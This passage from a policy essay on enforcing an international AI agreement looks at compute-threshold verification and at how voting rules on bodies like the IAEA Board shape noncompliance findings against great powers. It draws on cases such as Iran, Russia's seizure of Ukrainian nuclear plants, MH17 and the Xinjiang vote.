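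Relying on the accused state's own sensors would have been worse. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the US government reported in 2020 that China had a practice of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The key recording in this case came from Kazakhstan. An AI body that relied on meters in the accused state's data centres would have no station across the border to use if that state blocked access.

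### Tips from the accused state's rivals

A secretariat can't inspect a site it doesn't know about, so it often needs someone to tell it where to look. The states with the best information are usually rivals of the accused. They may want to inform the secretariat without revealing how they found out, since sharing an intercepted call or a close-up satellite image can expose a source that took years to develop.

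The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. They collected data on the intelligence that governments gave the IAEA and found that governments shared more after the agency became better at protecting secrets. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell. Other things changed over the same period, including the agency's inspection powers, so better secrecy may not be the only cause. Carnegie and Carson also warn that states with good intelligence gain a subtle influence over what the agency does, and that secrecy makes its conclusions harder for everyone else to check.

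The tip about Syria's reactor came too late. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, more than seven months after Israel had destroyed the reactor. ElBaradei complained publicly about the delay. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. Their samples still contained particles of processed uranium, so the agency's case no longer depended entirely on American photographs.

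A secretariat can probably make the best use of a rival's intelligence by treating it as a tip about where to send inspectors, then basing its report on what they find. If the accused state refuses to let them in, the secretariat has only the tip, and the state can call the report partisan. Iran has complained for years that the IAEA relies on fabricated documents from Israel and the United States.

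The problem would be particularly severe in an AI agreement between the United States and China. A tip about a secret data centre in one country would most likely come from the other's intelligence services, so almost every accusation would begin with a rival. Employees of the company or the data centre could provide information that neither government controlled, but at great risk to themselves.

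A secretariat can protect itself by openly rejecting bad tips. After ElBaradei dismissed documents that came through Washington, it was harder to claim that his agency believed whatever the Americans gave it. An AI secretariat that published how many tips it received and how many it found baseless would build a similar record without naming its sources.

### How many operations did the run use?

Even a data centre that everyone can see may leave a secretariat unable to prove a breach. Suppose satellite images and purchase records establish that a company ran 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, all on one model. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If every chip had worked at full speed, the total would be:

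1,000 × 989 × 10^12 operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Real training runs fall short of the chips' maximum speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of the maximum that a run achieves is its utilisation. At 30 per cent utilisation, this run used about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 50 per cent about 1.3 × 10^24. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, so the company broke the limit if its utilisation was above 39 per cent. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the training of its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so an ordinary, competently managed run could fall on either side of the limit.

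The estimate gets worse if the number of chips is uncertain too. The table shows the total after 30 days, in units of 10^23 FLOP, so anything above 10 is a breach.

| Utilisation | 800 chips | 1,000 chips | 1,200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 8.2 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| 50% | 10.3 | 12.8 | 15.4 |

A satellite can't measure utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum computing power that goes to useful arithmetic. Electricity use would show that the chips were busy, but not their utilisation, or whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions. The accused state would claim 30 per cent utilisation where its accuser had assumed 50. A government that wanted to avoid the vote could honestly say that the evidence was inconclusive, as many did about Lop Nur.

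Inspectors with inside access could answer the question much more easily, by reading the cluster's logs and comparing them with the electricity meters. They could also estimate the total by multiplying the model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and then by six. A model with 20 billion parameters that trained on 8 trillion tokens would have needed about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. If the two estimates differed widely, inspectors would have reason to suspect that someone had altered the records.

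The draft's reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP avoids most of the difficulty, because 1,000 H100s would pass it within 30 days at 0.4 per cent utilisation. If the government had reported nothing, the secretariat could say with confidence that the government had broken this rule, provided it could show that the chips were training a single model. Drafters who want findings that survive a great power's objections should set the reporting limit far below the level that worries them, so that even a poor outside estimate is enough to show a breach.

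### Evidence that needs less trust

Better technology could also reduce how much a board has to take on trust. In November 2026, Shih, Song and ten co-authors from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on how the two countries might check each other's promises about AI. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. They warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as talks with governments and industry.

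Of the three, oversight is the most familiar from arms control. Inspectors visit sites, question staff and examine records, none of which requires new technology. An AI agreement could start with these inspections as soon as the two governments admitted the inspectors. The obstacle is secrecy, because someone who can read all of a company's training logs might learn how to copy its model.

Proof-based methods are meant to get around that. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. In the example above, the company would prove that its run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP and keep everything else private. Doing this for an entire frontier training run is much harder than for a small calculation, and nobody appears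 to have demonstrated it publicly.

More limited tools are closer to use. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip, which can then issue a signed record of what ran. Companies developed it for commercial purposes. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, has tried a similar approach with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and according to an article in Lawfare, it could work at scale today. But Anthropic took part voluntarily, and a government trying to hide a training run would have much more reason to attack the hardware.

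Infrastructure-based verification would build the checks into data centres and chips. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the easier step would be to require data centres to hand over logs of how they were used, since data centres are visible. The harder step would come later, when chips could produce cryptographic evidence of their own work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, similarly concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others would need large investments in new equipment.

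All these records cover only the chips in the system. Even a perfect proof about 1,000 declared chips provides no information about another 1,000 in an undeclared building. The register of chips, the right to search for missing ones, and tips from rivals would therefore still matter.

Each side may also distrust monitoring equipment that the other builds. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. If Beijing suspects a chip it buys for ordinary use, it is unlikely to accept a finding that relies on a monitoring device from the same supplier, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese device. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss research that both sides can trust. In practice, that probably means designs that engineers from both countries can inspect,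 and devices that either side can pick at random and take apart.

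## Majority votes on a powerful state

A credible report still needs a majority vote from the governments on the Board. Great powers hold privileged seats, but each seat carries one vote and no member has a veto. To defeat a finding, a powerful state therefore has to win over or frighten other governments. A no vote helps it more than an abstention does. Both deny the accusers a vote, but a no vote also cancels out a yes vote.

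### Seats for the most advanced states

The Board has 13 designated and 22 elected members, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms, choosing 11 each September.

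The designated seats began as a privilege for suppliers. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) follows the negotiations from 1955, when governments expected the agency to distribute nuclear material and expertise. An early draft proposed a board of 16, with ten seats for the main contributors and producers. Belgium, which then ruled the Congo and its uranium mines, argued that the agency could not exist without the producers and that they should have seats as a right. Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and India's delegate warned of colonial rule in atomic form. The first Board, in 1957, had 13 designated members out of 23. Later enlargements mostly added elected seats, so the designated members can no longer win a vote alone.

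The Statute does not name the advanced states, but mostly the same ones return to the Board every year. By 1969 the United States was speaking of "11 de facto permanent members". When China joined the agency in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to create another designated seat for it, although members had been quarrelling over elected seats for seven years. A designated seat is not guaranteed, however. In 1977 the Board passed over South Africa, then under apartheid, and designated Egypt instead.

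Each country on the IAEA's Board has one vote, so Togo can cancel out the United States. People often call the Board weighted, but under weighted voting members would have different numbers of votes, perhaps according to their capacity. Only the allocation of seats is skewed. The IAEA now has 182 member states, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026). The 13 designated states make up 7 per cent of the membership and cast 37 per cent of the Board's votes, while the other 169 members share 22 seats.

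Governments find it very hard to change the distribution of seats later. In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved a Board of 43, but the change takes effect only if two-thirds of the members accept it. By 2025 that meant 120 governments, and Mayhew counts 68 that had accepted. An AI body could get stuck in the same way with the countries that led the field when it was founded. As a remedy for the IAEA, Spain proposed in 1982 to give designated seats to the countries with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. An AI agreement could use declared computing capacity instead, which would also give governments a reason to declare their chips.

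### How abstention lowers the bar

Under Article VI.E of the Statute, the Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the agency's budget, but a simple majority is enough for a finding of noncompliance. A member that abstains does not count as voting, so a finding passes whenever the yes votes outnumber the no votes.

| Members abstaining or absent | Votes cast | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 18 |
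| 5 | 30 | 16 |
| 13 | 22 | 12 |
| 20 | 15 | 8 |

The third row shows the finding against Iran in June 2025, which Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed. Nineteen members voted for it, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote, as Liechtenstein and Gambrell reported in *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran* (2025). A majority of the 22 votes cast was 12, so the finding would have passed even if seven of its supporters had voted against it.

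The finding would still have passed, by four votes to three, if 15 of its 19 supporters had also abstained. Each supporter that abstains instead reduces the lead by one, and each that votes no reduces it by two. To overcome the lead of 16, Iran would have needed 16 supporters to abstain or eight to vote no, since a tie defeats a proposal.

Abstention is therefore convenient for a government that fears the accused state but does not want to defend it. The government avoids joining the accusers, and the finding may pass anyway. If the accused state only frightens its critics into abstaining, a small group of determined opponents can still outvote it.

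In the Iranian case, the abstentions did not change the outcome, because 19 votes is also a majority of all 35 members. The rule matters when support falls below 18.

Board members can obstruct a finding more by staying away than by abstaining. Two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members, must be present for a quorum. Members who attend and abstain count towards the quorum, but if 12 stayed away, the Board could not vote. An accused state with enough supporters could also try to make the finding require a two-thirds majority, because Article VI.E lets the Board add new categories of question to that requirement by simple majority. Some governments that would be embarrassed to vote against the finding itself might support this change on procedural grounds.

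The Board votes behind closed doors, but this gives its members little protection. Diplomats passed the vote count on Iran to the reporters Liechtenstein and Gambrell the same day, along with the names of the three opponents. Any government that votes against a great power has to assume the great power will find out. A secret ballot would help, and the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, used one in 2018 in a dispute between Qatar and four of its neighbours.

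### Russia and Ukraine's nuclear plants

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and seized the closed Chernobyl nuclear plant that day. The IAEA Board met on 2 March and adopted a resolution the next day. The Board deplored Russia's actions and called on it to stop all actions at Ukraine's nuclear sites, so that the Ukrainian authorities could regain control. It censured a permanent member of the Security Council within a week of the invasion, compared with the three years it took to make its finding against Syria.

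Three more resolutions followed by March 2024. Only Russia and China voted against any of them, according to diplomats' counts.

| IAEA Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| September 2022 | 26 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| November 2022 | 24 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| March 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

Support fell by six votes in two years, although the yearly change in the Board's elected members may explain part of the decline. India, Pakistan, South Africa, Senegal and Vietnam abstained in the first vote. Several of them bought weapons from Russia or had old political ties to it, but none voted no, which would have helped Russia more than abstaining.

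The resolutions did little to change Russia's conduct. Its troops captured the much larger Zaporizhzhia plant in the night after the first vote. They left Chernobyl at the end of March, as part of a general retreat from northern Ukraine. In October 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to take over the Zaporizhzhia plant as federal property. The IAEA had stationed a permanent team of experts at the plant that September, but it needed Russia's agreement to do so. Three years later the agency's General Conference adopted another resolution on the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025).

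These votes are good evidence that a majority on the Board will condemn a great power by name, but weaker evidence that it would find one in noncompliance, because none of the four resolutions held that Russia had broken a safeguards agreement. The plants come under Ukraine's agreement with the agency, to which Russia is not a party. The members could all see that Russian soldiers were in the plants, and they did not have to decide which of Russia's safeguards obligations this violated.

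### The finding on flight MH17

The ICAO Council found that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022 under Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. On 12 May 2025 the Council agreed that their claims were well founded in fact and in law, and it issued its reasoned decision on 30 June. This was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states.

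ICAO announced the result without giving a vote count, but the Chicago Convention requires approval by a majority of all Council members, not just of those voting, so at least 19 of the 36 must have supported the decision. The convention also bars the parties to a dispute from voting on it. The IAEA's Statute has no such bar, and Russia voted on all four resolutions about its own conduct.

The rule in the MH17 case was unusually clear because nobody disputed that states may not shoot down airliners. Russia denied the facts and its responsibility. By the time of the vote, international investigators had spent years tracing the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court had convicted three men of murder in their absence. A finding against a great power over AI would rarely have that much evidence.

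Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024 and rejected the result. In September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice, as the convention allows. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this type until the court rules. When Qatar's neighbours appealed against earlier Council decisions, the court took two years. Drafters of an AI agreement who want to offer an appeal should decide whether the finding stays in force in the meantime. If it does not, an accused state can continue the training that was found noncompliant until the appeal is decided.

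### The refusal to debate Xinjiang

China did better than Russia in a vote on a much milder proposal. On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published a report on Xinjiang, the region in western China where authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The report concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States and its partners then asked the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, to debate the report at its next session. They did not ask the Council to condemn China or open an investigation.

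The Council rejected the proposal on 6 October by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The majority included Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar, Senegal and the United Arab Emirates, all countries with large Muslim populations. China voted no, but the proposal would have failed without its vote.

The next day, the same 47 governments voted on a proposal to appoint an independent expert to monitor human rights inside Russia. It also received 17 votes and passed, although it was more intrusive than a debate.

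| Human Rights Council vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on Xinjiang, 6 October 2022 | 17 | 19 | 11 | Rejected |
| Expert on Russia, 7 October 2022 | 17 | 6 | 24 | Adopted |

The two proposals had equal support, but most of the other governments abstained on Russia, while most voted no on China. Both proposals would have failed under ICAO's rule, which requires a majority of all members. Under the IAEA's rule, which the Human Rights Council shares, Russia lost because its friends and the governments that feared it mostly abstained.

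Some of the 19 governments that voted no probably had reasons other than fear. Many governments dislike resolutions that single out one country, partly because they could be next. China's ambassador appealed to this worry when he told the Council that any other developing country might become the next target. Indonesia argued that a debate would achieve little without China's consent. Some governments probably believed these arguments, while others probably used them as a respectable reason to do what China wanted. The vote count alone does not show which governments did which.

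### When governments abstain and when they vote no

China had more to offer than Russia. By 2022 it was the largest trading partner of most countries in Africa and much of Asia, and a major lender to many of them. Russia's weapons, grain and energy mattered a great deal to some governments, but its reach was much narrower. A government that expects a loan or a new railway from China has a reason to vote with China rather than abstain. Threats against individual states can have the same effect.

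Russia was also far more isolated than China. On 2 March 2022, the day before the Vienna vote, the UN General Assembly had demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. A government that voted with Russia in Vienna would have had very few others on its side. In the Xinjiang vote, a government that sided with China was joined by 18 others, many from its own region. A no vote becomes easier to defend as more governments cast it, so an accused state gains a lot from organising its supporters early.

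The closeness of the vote probably matters too. When the accusers lead by 20 votes, the accused has little reason to use up favours persuading abstainers to vote no. In the Xinjiang vote, every government knew that its choice might decide the result. If three of the 19 governments that voted against the debate had abstained, it would have gone ahead by 17 votes to 16.

Clear rules seem to have had less influence than these political factors. Russia lost under the clear rule against shooting at airliners, but it also lost at the IAEA, where the Board never identified a safeguards obligation that Russia had broken. The human rights office had looked for possible crimes under established law, yet the Council refused to discuss its report. There are too few cases to separate the effect of clear rules from that of Russia's isolation. A clear rule may still help governments that are willing to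 vote yes but need a public justification.

### An AI finding before today's Board

The IAEA Board's current membership allows a rough test of how a vote on an AI noncompliance finding might go. The test assumes that an AI body has the same 35 members and voting rule as the Board, that the United States and China have both accepted the obligation, and that the secretariat has reported a serious breach with good evidence.

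Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) lists the 11 new members elected to the Board in September 2026: Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden. They joined the 11 elected a year earlier, whom Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) names. Most of the designated members stay the same each year. Argentina and Brazil usually take turns in one designated seat, so Argentina presumably holds it while Brazil has an elected seat. The Netherlands probably holds another designated seat, since Kommersant names it among the members, and any likely replacement would also be a Western European country.

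| Group | Members | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States and its allies or close partners | United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Japan, Lithuania, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden | 17 |
| China and its likely supporters | China, Russia, Niger | 3 |
| Uncommitted | Angola, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Honduras, India, Jordan, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Togo | 15 |

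Niger is in the second group because it joined Russia and China in opposing a resolution on Iran in November 2025. The third group includes both Argentina, whose present government is close to the United States, and South Africa, which has often been closer to China and Russia.

If all 17 countries in the first group voted yes and the 15 uncommitted members abstained, a finding against China would pass by 17 votes to 3. China could force a tie only if 14 of those 15 voted no.

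The Xinjiang vote suggests a more hostile assumption. Excluding China, Japan, South Korea and today's NATO members, the Human Rights Council had 33 members. Eighteen voted no, 11 abstained and four voted yes. If the 15 uncommitted members of the IAEA Board split in the same proportions, about eight would vote no, five would abstain and two would vote yes. The finding would then pass 19 to 11.

China would lose that vote mainly because the United States and its allies or partners hold almost half the seats on the Board. By contrast, NATO countries, Japan and South Korea held only 13 of the 47 seats at the Human Rights Council. But if eight of the allies were afraid to vote against China and abstained, the vote would be tied at 11 to 11 and the finding would fail.

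Some of the uncommitted members might also be easier to win over than they were on Xinjiang. Very few countries have companies that train frontier models, so a finding against China on AI would not set a precedent that threatens most of them. However, China could promise the uncommitted members cheap models, chips or data centres, which would give them a direct interest in letting its developers continue.

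**Against the United States.** The accusers would start with three votes, and the American allies would decide the outcome. If seven of the uncommitted members voted yes and the other eight abstained, the accusers would have ten yes votes.

| What the 16 allies and partners do | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vote no | 10 | 17 | 8 | Fails |
| Half vote no, half abstain | 10 | 9 | 16 | Passes |
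| All abstain | 10 | 1 | 24 | Passes |

If all the allies voted no, the finding could pass only if every other member voted yes, including India, Saudi Arabia and Argentina. One abstention would produce a 17–17 tie. If all the allies abstained, China and Russia could outvote the United States by themselves.

American allies have not voted consistently on US invasions, so their loyalty is hard to predict. In 1983 the UN General Assembly deplored the US invasion of Grenada by 108 votes to 9, and none of the United States' NATO allies voted with it. But in 1989 Britain, France and Canada joined the United States in voting against a Security Council resolution deploring the invasion of Panama. On AI, many allies would depend on American models and chips, which might make them reluctant to vote against the United States. But they might also be alarmed if an American company had secretly trained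 a dangerous system, and a finding of noncompliance might be the safest way to put pressure on Washington.

The middle row of the table is probably the most realistic, but it is also the least stable, because the United States could reverse the result by persuading a single abstaining government to vote no. It might also prevent the vote. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft resolution under American pressure at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025.

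A finding against China would also carry more political weight than one against the United States. Under the hostile assumption, 19 governments would support a finding against China, more than half the Board. A finding against the United States could pass with ten votes and would be just as valid legally, but Washington would point out that 25 of the 35 governments had declined to support it.

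## Consensus, vetoes and weighted votes inside the body

The United States or China might refuse to join an AI body if it needed other governments' help to defeat a finding, as it does on the IAEA's Board. Drafters who want both as members could choose a rule that protects them better. Existing organisations offer several such rules, which differ mainly in who can block a decision.

| Rule | Where it applies | Who can block |
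|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | US–Russian commissions on nuclear arms | Any member, including the accused |
| Consensus minus the accused | European security conference, from 1992 | Any member except the accused |
| Reverse consensus | World Trade Organization panel reports | Only all the members together |
| Two-thirds of all members | Chemical-weapons council of 41 | Any 14 members |
| Majorities in two blocs | Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch | Half of either bloc, or three of ten members overall |
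| Weighted votes, 85% needed | Major decisions of the International Monetary Fund | Members with more than 15% of the votes, so the United States alone |

### Six ways to count votes

The earliest international organisations used unanimity, at a time when people believed that nobody could impose a decision on a state against its will, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, a survey by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Consensus has the same effect in a dispute, because any member, including the accused state, can block a decision by objecting.

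In the joint American and Russian commissions under the START treaties, both sides had to agree on every resolution and interpretation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, describes this rule and notes that the proceedings were confidential. The first commission helped to resolve several disputes, but neither commission could rule against one side. When the United States concluded in January 2023 that Russia was violating the New START treaty by refusing inspections, the State Department reported this finding to Congress. The New START commission hadn't met since October 2021.

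The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe removed the accused state's veto in January 1992. Its members agreed that they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments, although only through political steps outside that state's territory. That July they used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia had no ally willing to block the decision, and even Russia accepted it. A great power would be harder to isolate. The conference's successor, the OSCE, still had this rule when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, could have blocked any such decision on its own.

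Reverse consensus makes it much harder for the accused government to block a ruling. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of independent experts rules on a dispute, and the members adopt its report unless all of them, including the winning government, agree to reject it. Before 1995, under the WTO's predecessor, adoption required ordinary consensus. Panels ruled against the European Community's restrictions on banana imports in 1993 and 1994, and the Community blocked both reports. After the rule changed, Guatemala, one of the original complainants, brought a similar case together with Ecuador, Honduras, Mexico and the United States, and in 1997 the WTO adopted the ruling against the Community. Because the defendant and the core of the dispute stayed the same, this comparison shows the effect of a voting rule more clearly than most.

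No single state can block a finding at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but a finding needs broad support. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all members, so a proposal needs 28 votes and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In July 2020 the Council condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions. The decision would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

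Under this rule, a resolution of the IAEA's Board would need 24 votes, two-thirds of the whole Board. The June 2025 finding against Iran received 19 and would have failed. Of the four resolutions against Russia over Ukraine's nuclear plants, the first three would have passed and the last would have failed. If the United States and its allies and partners on today's Board, 17 members in all, voted for a finding against China, it would still need seven more votes.

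The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required what Forethought calls concurrent majorities, a majority in each of several blocs. The protocol's enforcement branch had ten members, usually four from industrialised countries and six from developing ones. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast and a majority within each group. The branch found Greece in noncompliance in 2008 over its system for counting emissions. It never judged either of today's major AI powers, because the United States didn't ratify the protocol and China had no emissions target under it.

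If an AI body had one bloc around the United States and another around China, a finding against China would need a majority of China's own partners. China could block the finding by keeping half of them on its side, which is weaker protection than a veto but probably enough in practice. However, a finding that passed would be very hard to dismiss as the work of a rival bloc.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives members votes roughly in proportion to the money they put in. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and can block any decision that needs 85 per cent, including the expulsion of a member. Most other decisions need only a majority of the weighted votes cast. In 2013 the IMF's board censured Argentina by this lower threshold for failing to provide accurate economic statistics, the first time it had censured a member on such grounds. The United States could not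 have blocked a censure on its own, so a member's power to block a decision depends on the threshold as well as its share of the votes.

### Who could declare a breach under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty uses full consensus in an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but with only two members it is much closer to a START commission.

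Suppose China suspects that the United States has an undeclared cluster of AI chips. Under Article XI, it notifies the US government and waits for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't satisfy China, it can ask the council to settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection. Article X requires consensus for the inspection, so the United States would have to approve an inspection of itself. Both China and the United States would also have to accept the inspectors. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

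If the inspectors did find the cluster, the case would go back to the council. Once the council "determines there was a violation", Article XI lets it require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forceful action by other members. But the article has no voting rule and doesn't bar the accused from taking part. Article III's general rule requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, but the draft doesn't define "proactive". The United States could prevent a finding whether or not a determination counts as proactive, because it could either block consensus or force a one-to-one tie that the draft has no way to break.

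The technical body can't fill the gap, because each council member can veto its decisions. For example, Article IV lets the technical body order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities during a training run, but the government hosting the run could veto the order. The draft still makes the evidence hard to suppress, since the technical body must pass all its information to both powers. China would know what the inspectors had found in the United States, even if the council never ruled on it.

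Article XII lets any member act without a finding. When there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, a member may take what the draft calls protective actions, from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. These are supposed to be a last resort, but the member needs no prior approval from the council, so in effect it decides for itself whether a breach has occurred.

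The council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could block a ruling on its own action. The consensus rule therefore protects a power that attacks on a false accusation as well as one that breaks the training limits. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days in the hope that members will wait for the council's ruling before they act, but in a dispute between the United States and China, neither could count on getting a ruling.

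Smaller countries would have no such protection. If France or India joined the agreement without a council seat, the United States and China could together find it in violation, and it could not stop them. Its best hope would be for one of them to object on its behalf. The draft's council could therefore find nearly any country in violation except the United States and China, which do most frontier AI development.

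A veto makes the agreement stricter when it applies to approving training runs rather than to finding violations. A monitored run can't legally begin without written approval from both powers' inspectors, so a US inspector could stop a Chinese run by withholding a signature, without proving anything. But if the two powers disagree about a suspected violation, it goes unjudged.

Scher and colleagues give a political reason for this structure. They argue that no AI agreement is viable unless both the United States and China join, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. They write that letting each power verify compliance for itself gives it the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. They want to keep the council small because every extra member makes it slower to change the rules. They leave its membership to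 negotiation and expect that other influential states may get seats.

### Why removing the accused isn't enough

A simple fix would be to bar the accused state from voting, as the Chicago Convention does in aviation disputes. On a board of 35 with equal votes, this removes one vote and seldom changes the result, but in the MIRI council it would leave China as the only judge of a case against the United States. China would usually be the accuser as well. No US government is likely to accept that, and China wouldn't accept the same arrangement for a case against itself.

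A larger council would avoid leaving the rival as sole judge, but only if it also gave up consensus. Suppose Britain, India and Brazil joined the United States and China. In a case against the United States, consensus would require the other four members to agree, so one objection would block a finding. If the four could decide by majority, two objections would be needed for a tie. Neither power could then dictate the result alone, though both would probably fight hard over which countries got the new seats.

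Drafters could also change what happens when members don't agree. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default, so an inspection goes ahead only if every council member approves. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

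The convention's rule is a much better fit for an agreement between rivals, because the accused can't stop an inspection by refusing to agree to it. The Council can still reject a frivolous request, which gives some protection against abuse. However, the rule remains untested, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

### Votes weighted by computing power

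An AI body could instead give each member votes in proportion to its computing power, much as the IMF bases votes largely on members' financial contributions. Wasil and colleagues observe that international agreements often give extra power to states with advanced capabilities, as the IAEA does with its designated seats. Weighted votes would go further, and might appeal to the United States, which has the most computing power.

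Suppose, for illustration, that a body has six members who share 100 votes. The United States has 70, China 15, the European Union 6, and Britain, Japan and India 3 each. If a finding needs more than half the votes, the United States can pass or defeat any proposal by itself. It could find China in noncompliance alone, and the other members could not make a finding against the United States without its consent.

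Barring the accused from voting only makes this look fairer. In a case against China, 85 votes remain and the United States has 70 of them, so it still decides alone. In a case against the United States, 30 votes remain and a finding needs at least 16. China has 15 and the other four members have 15 between them, so China can pass a finding with just one of them, but no finding can pass without China.

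The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. It counts the winning coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose if that member left. With the United States barred, every winning coalition consists of China and at least one of the other four. There are 2^4 − 1 = 15 such coalitions, and China is critical in all of them. Each other member is critical only when it is China's sole partner, which happens once. The total is 15 + 4 = 19, so the shares are:

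- China: 15/19, or about 79 per cent
- The European Union, Britain, Japan and India: 1/19 each, or about 5 per cent

China has half of the remaining votes but nearly four-fifths of the power. The European Union has twice as many votes as India but the same influence.

Current estimates are even more lopsided than the example. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. All other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. If votes matched these shares and the United States were barred from voting, China would hold 15 of the remaining 25 votes and would no longer need a partner.

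| Who votes | Illustrative weights (70, 15, others 15) | UN panel's estimate (75, 15, others 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | United States decides alone | United States decides alone |
| Everyone except the United States | China needs one partner | China decides alone |
| Everyone except China | United States decides alone | United States decides alone |

Raising the threshold to two-thirds would not solve the problem. On the panel's figures, China would have 60 per cent of the votes in a case against the United States, so it could block a finding but would again need a partner to make one. The United States would have 88 per cent in a case against China and would decide alone, as before. Weights based on computing power therefore either protect the leading power from a finding or give its main rival the largest say in the case.

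Countries would also argue over the weights. The panel's estimate leaves out smaller systems, and nobody can count secret ones. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, any of the three countries might claim the votes. A government could also gain influence by building more data centres, even though the agreement is meant to restrain AI development.

Capping the largest member's votes would help more than raising the threshold. The United States held about 61 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, when it was founded in 1964. Intelsat's permanent agreement, in force from 1973, limited any one member of its board to 40 per cent. Suppose the AI body in the example applied the same cap after barring the accused, and divided the excess votes equally among the other four members. In a case against the United States, China would have 40 per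 cent of the votes and the other four would have 60 per cent together. China could pass a finding with any one of them, but all four together could also pass one without China. A case against China would work the same way, with the United States in China's place.

The main argument for the cap is that it would make the two powers equally exposed. But the United States would have to give up most of its advantage, and it might then prefer equal votes on a board with many of its allies.

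### The rule China accepted for its own organisation

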